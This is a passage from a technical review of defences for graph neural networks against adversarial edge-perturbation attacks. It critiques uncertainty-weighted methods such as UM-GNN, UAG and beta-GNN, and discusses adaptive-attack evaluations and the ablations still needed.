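The node weights are supposed to reduce the influence of uncertain predictions. The published formula does the reverse. With U for the entropy of a node's averaged prediction, it gives each node a weight proportional to exp(−α), where

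α = log(1 / (1 + U))

so exp(−α) equals 1 + U, which grows with uncertainty. On Cora, a node with the maximum entropy of 1.95 would count almost three times as much as a node with zero entropy. The 2020 preprint has the same formula. It could be a misprint for α = log(1 + U), which would give the most uncertain node about a third of the weight of a certain one. Even this is a mild correction, since the most misleading predictions would keep a third of their influence.

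In one test, each of 100 papers was attacked individually, with as many edges changed as the paper had links. UM-GNN misclassified 21% of the targets on Cora and 23% on Citeseer, compared with 78% and 73% for the GCN. Under attacks on the whole graph, UM-GNN's accuracy gains were smaller when the attacks were more sophisticated: 5 to 10 points or more under random edges, up to 15 under DICE, 3 to 5 under Metattack, and only 1 to 2 under projected gradient descent.

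The 21% can be explained without uncertainty. An MLP trained without a GCN had an accuracy of 55.1% on Cora. If it did equally well on the targets, it would misclassify 45% of them, so ignoring the edges would account for more than half of the improvement. Learning from the GCN could explain the rest. Each attack altered the edges of only one target, so most of the GCN's predictions for the other papers should have remained sound, and the MLP could learn from thousands of them instead of 140 labels. One wrong prediction for the target would have little effect on that training, whatever its weight.

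### Learning how much to rely on the graph

Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *β-GNN*, dispense with uncertainty estimates. They train a GNN and an MLP together and combine their outputs:

ŷ = β ŷ_GNN + (1 − β) ŷ_MLP

The network learns a single β for all nodes during training. If an attack makes the graph less useful, β should fall, giving the MLP more weight.

The table shows accuracy when Nettack changed five edges per target, or when Metattack changed 20% of all edges. β-GNN here combines a GCN with an MLP. Robust GCN ran out of memory on PubMed. Unlike the other two graphs, Chameleon lacks homophily.

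| Graph and attack | GCN | Robust GCN | MLP | β-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Nettack | 52.8% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 64.0% |
| Cora, Metattack | 58.7% | 57.7% | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| PubMed, Nettack | 68.9% | – | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| PubMed, Metattack | 77.2% | – | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| Chameleon, Nettack | 61.5% | 50.9% | 47.8% | 61.1% |
| Chameleon, Metattack | 51.5% | 41.9% | 48.3% | 52.7% |

β-GNN's largest gain over the GCN was 14 points, on PubMed under Nettack. This is also the least convincing gain, because the MLP alone did better than the combination. The MLP also beat the versions of β-GNN built on two other GNNs, which reached 84.3% and 83.9%. The combination did better than either part on Cora, and on PubMed under Metattack, but made little difference on Chameleon.

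Aslan and colleagues also propose using β to measure how badly an attack has damaged the graph. In most of their tests on PubMed, the values of β during training differed between clean and attacked graphs. An exception was GAT under Nettack, where the values overlapped even though accuracy improved from 71.7% to 84.3%. They acknowledge that the separation is not guaranteed.

Even a clear separation would be hard to use. As with variance, a defender with a poisoned graph has no clean value for comparison, and a low β could mean that the edges were never very informative. Because β is a single number, it also cannot show which nodes the attacker targeted. β is learned only from labelled nodes on which the two networks disagree, so an attack that harms test nodes without affecting the labelled ones might leave it unchanged.

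### Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence

Most of the optimized attacks in these tests were prepared on an ordinary GCN. They select edges that harm a GCN, so almost any change in how a network uses edges could make them less effective. Gains under such attacks therefore do not show that the attacked nodes can be identified by their variance.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues classified 49 defences, selected seven before running any experiments, and designed adaptive attacks against each of the seven. Their attacker knows the model, its weights, the data and the defence. For each number of changed edges, they kept the strongest attack they found.

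Their measure of robustness to attacks on the whole graph is 0% for a defence that does no better than an MLP and 100% for one that is always correct. They stop counting once an attack has made the GNN less accurate than the MLP, because ignoring the graph is then the better defence. For attacks on individual nodes, they use the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changes.

The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average, compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were hardly better. The worst was SVD-GCN, which simplifies the graph before training. Its accuracy on a version of Cora fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges. Two defences kept some of their advantage in some settings. One, GRAND, trains on several randomly masked copies of the features,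 and the other replaces the average over neighbours with a form of median. Neither uses variance to identify attacked nodes.

Robust GCN was among the seven, and attacking it took little ingenuity. Its attention values change smoothly with the edges, so an attacker can follow the gradient through them. For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues only had to increase a small constant to keep the calculation numerically stable. UAG and UM-GNN appear in their classification, but they did not attack either, and β-GNN came later. (They also classified, but did not attack, the random-graph methods of Elinas and colleagues and of Regol and colleagues.)

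An adaptive attack could evade the variance part of UAG by using papers with low variance. In the example above, S had a variance of 0.10 and its edge to P had a weight of 0.26. If the attacker chose a paper with a variance of 0.02 instead, the weight would be 0.76. Such papers should be common among the typical members of another topic. Similarly, GNNGuard weakens edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and the strongest attacks on it link nodes with very similar features. The topic count in UAG may be harder to evade, because a link to another topic tends to increase the number of topics nearby.

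Mujkanovic and colleagues found no clear tendency for attacks on the whole graph to concentrate on nodes with few links. If dropout variance is high mainly at such nodes, as it tends to be when each node has its own mask, it will miss many of the nodes these attacks damage.

### Later evaluations

Mujkanovic and colleagues released their collection of about 2,700 altered graphs as a "unit test" for new defences. A defence that fails on one of these graphs is not robust, but passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, since SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed against it. *GPromptShield* (2026), a defence for adapting pretrained graph models to new tasks, uses this collection. *RGDM* (2026), which adds synthetic structure to a graph before training, reports that its method still improves robustness when Metattack targets the final augmented graph, but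 limits this claim to the tested attacks and a fixed number of changes.

Other researchers question whether an all-knowing attacker is the right standard. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments in which neither the attacker nor the defender knew the other's method. When Nettack changed one edge per target before training on Cora, a GCN misclassified 33.5% of the targets and GNNGuard only 7.5%. The team ran an adaptive version of just one attack, and that version did only marginally better than the original. But they deliberately left out attacks designed to circumvent a particular defence, so their results do not contradict those of Mujkanovic and colleagues.

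They also found that the choice of targets and the training of the attacked model can completely distort results. Zhang and colleagues used the usual selection of 40 targets for their Bayesian GCN. This selection may include too few nodes with many links, which makes attacks look stronger.

### Variance or simply weaker edges?

Even without an adaptive attacker, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the uncertainty estimates, because a defence that relies less on edges should do better when many edges are false, whether or not it identifies the false ones.

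UAG has the most informative ablations (tests that remove or replace one part of a method). Under random edges, the version using only dropout variance and the version using only topic counts both beat Robust GCN. The version using both usually did best. Attention based on variance can therefore help, but the variance-only version also weakens edges in general.

In another ablation, Feng, Wang and colleagues gave all edges the same fixed weight. Under random attack, accuracy held up better with lower weights, so weakening every edge helps even when the weights contain no information about individual nodes. UAG's weights also moved towards zero as the attack grew stronger. Feng, Wang and colleagues argue that UAG has the advantage of adapting the weight to each node, but they do not measure how much this adaptation improves accuracy at the same average edge weight.

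Shanthamallu and colleagues do not report a version of UM-GNN with equal node weights. This would be the obvious control, and it would be especially useful given the doubt about their formula. β-GNN provides indirect evidence on whether uncertainty-based weights are needed, because it improves accuracy under attack without measuring the uncertainty of individual nodes.

A better test of UAG would randomly shuffle its attention values among nodes, perhaps only among those with the same number of links. The edges would be about as weak overall, but the attention values would no longer match the variances. If accuracy under attack stayed the same, the variance would have contributed nothing beyond weakening the edges. If accuracy fell, the next step would be to repeat the comparison against an attacker who chooses neighbours with low variance.
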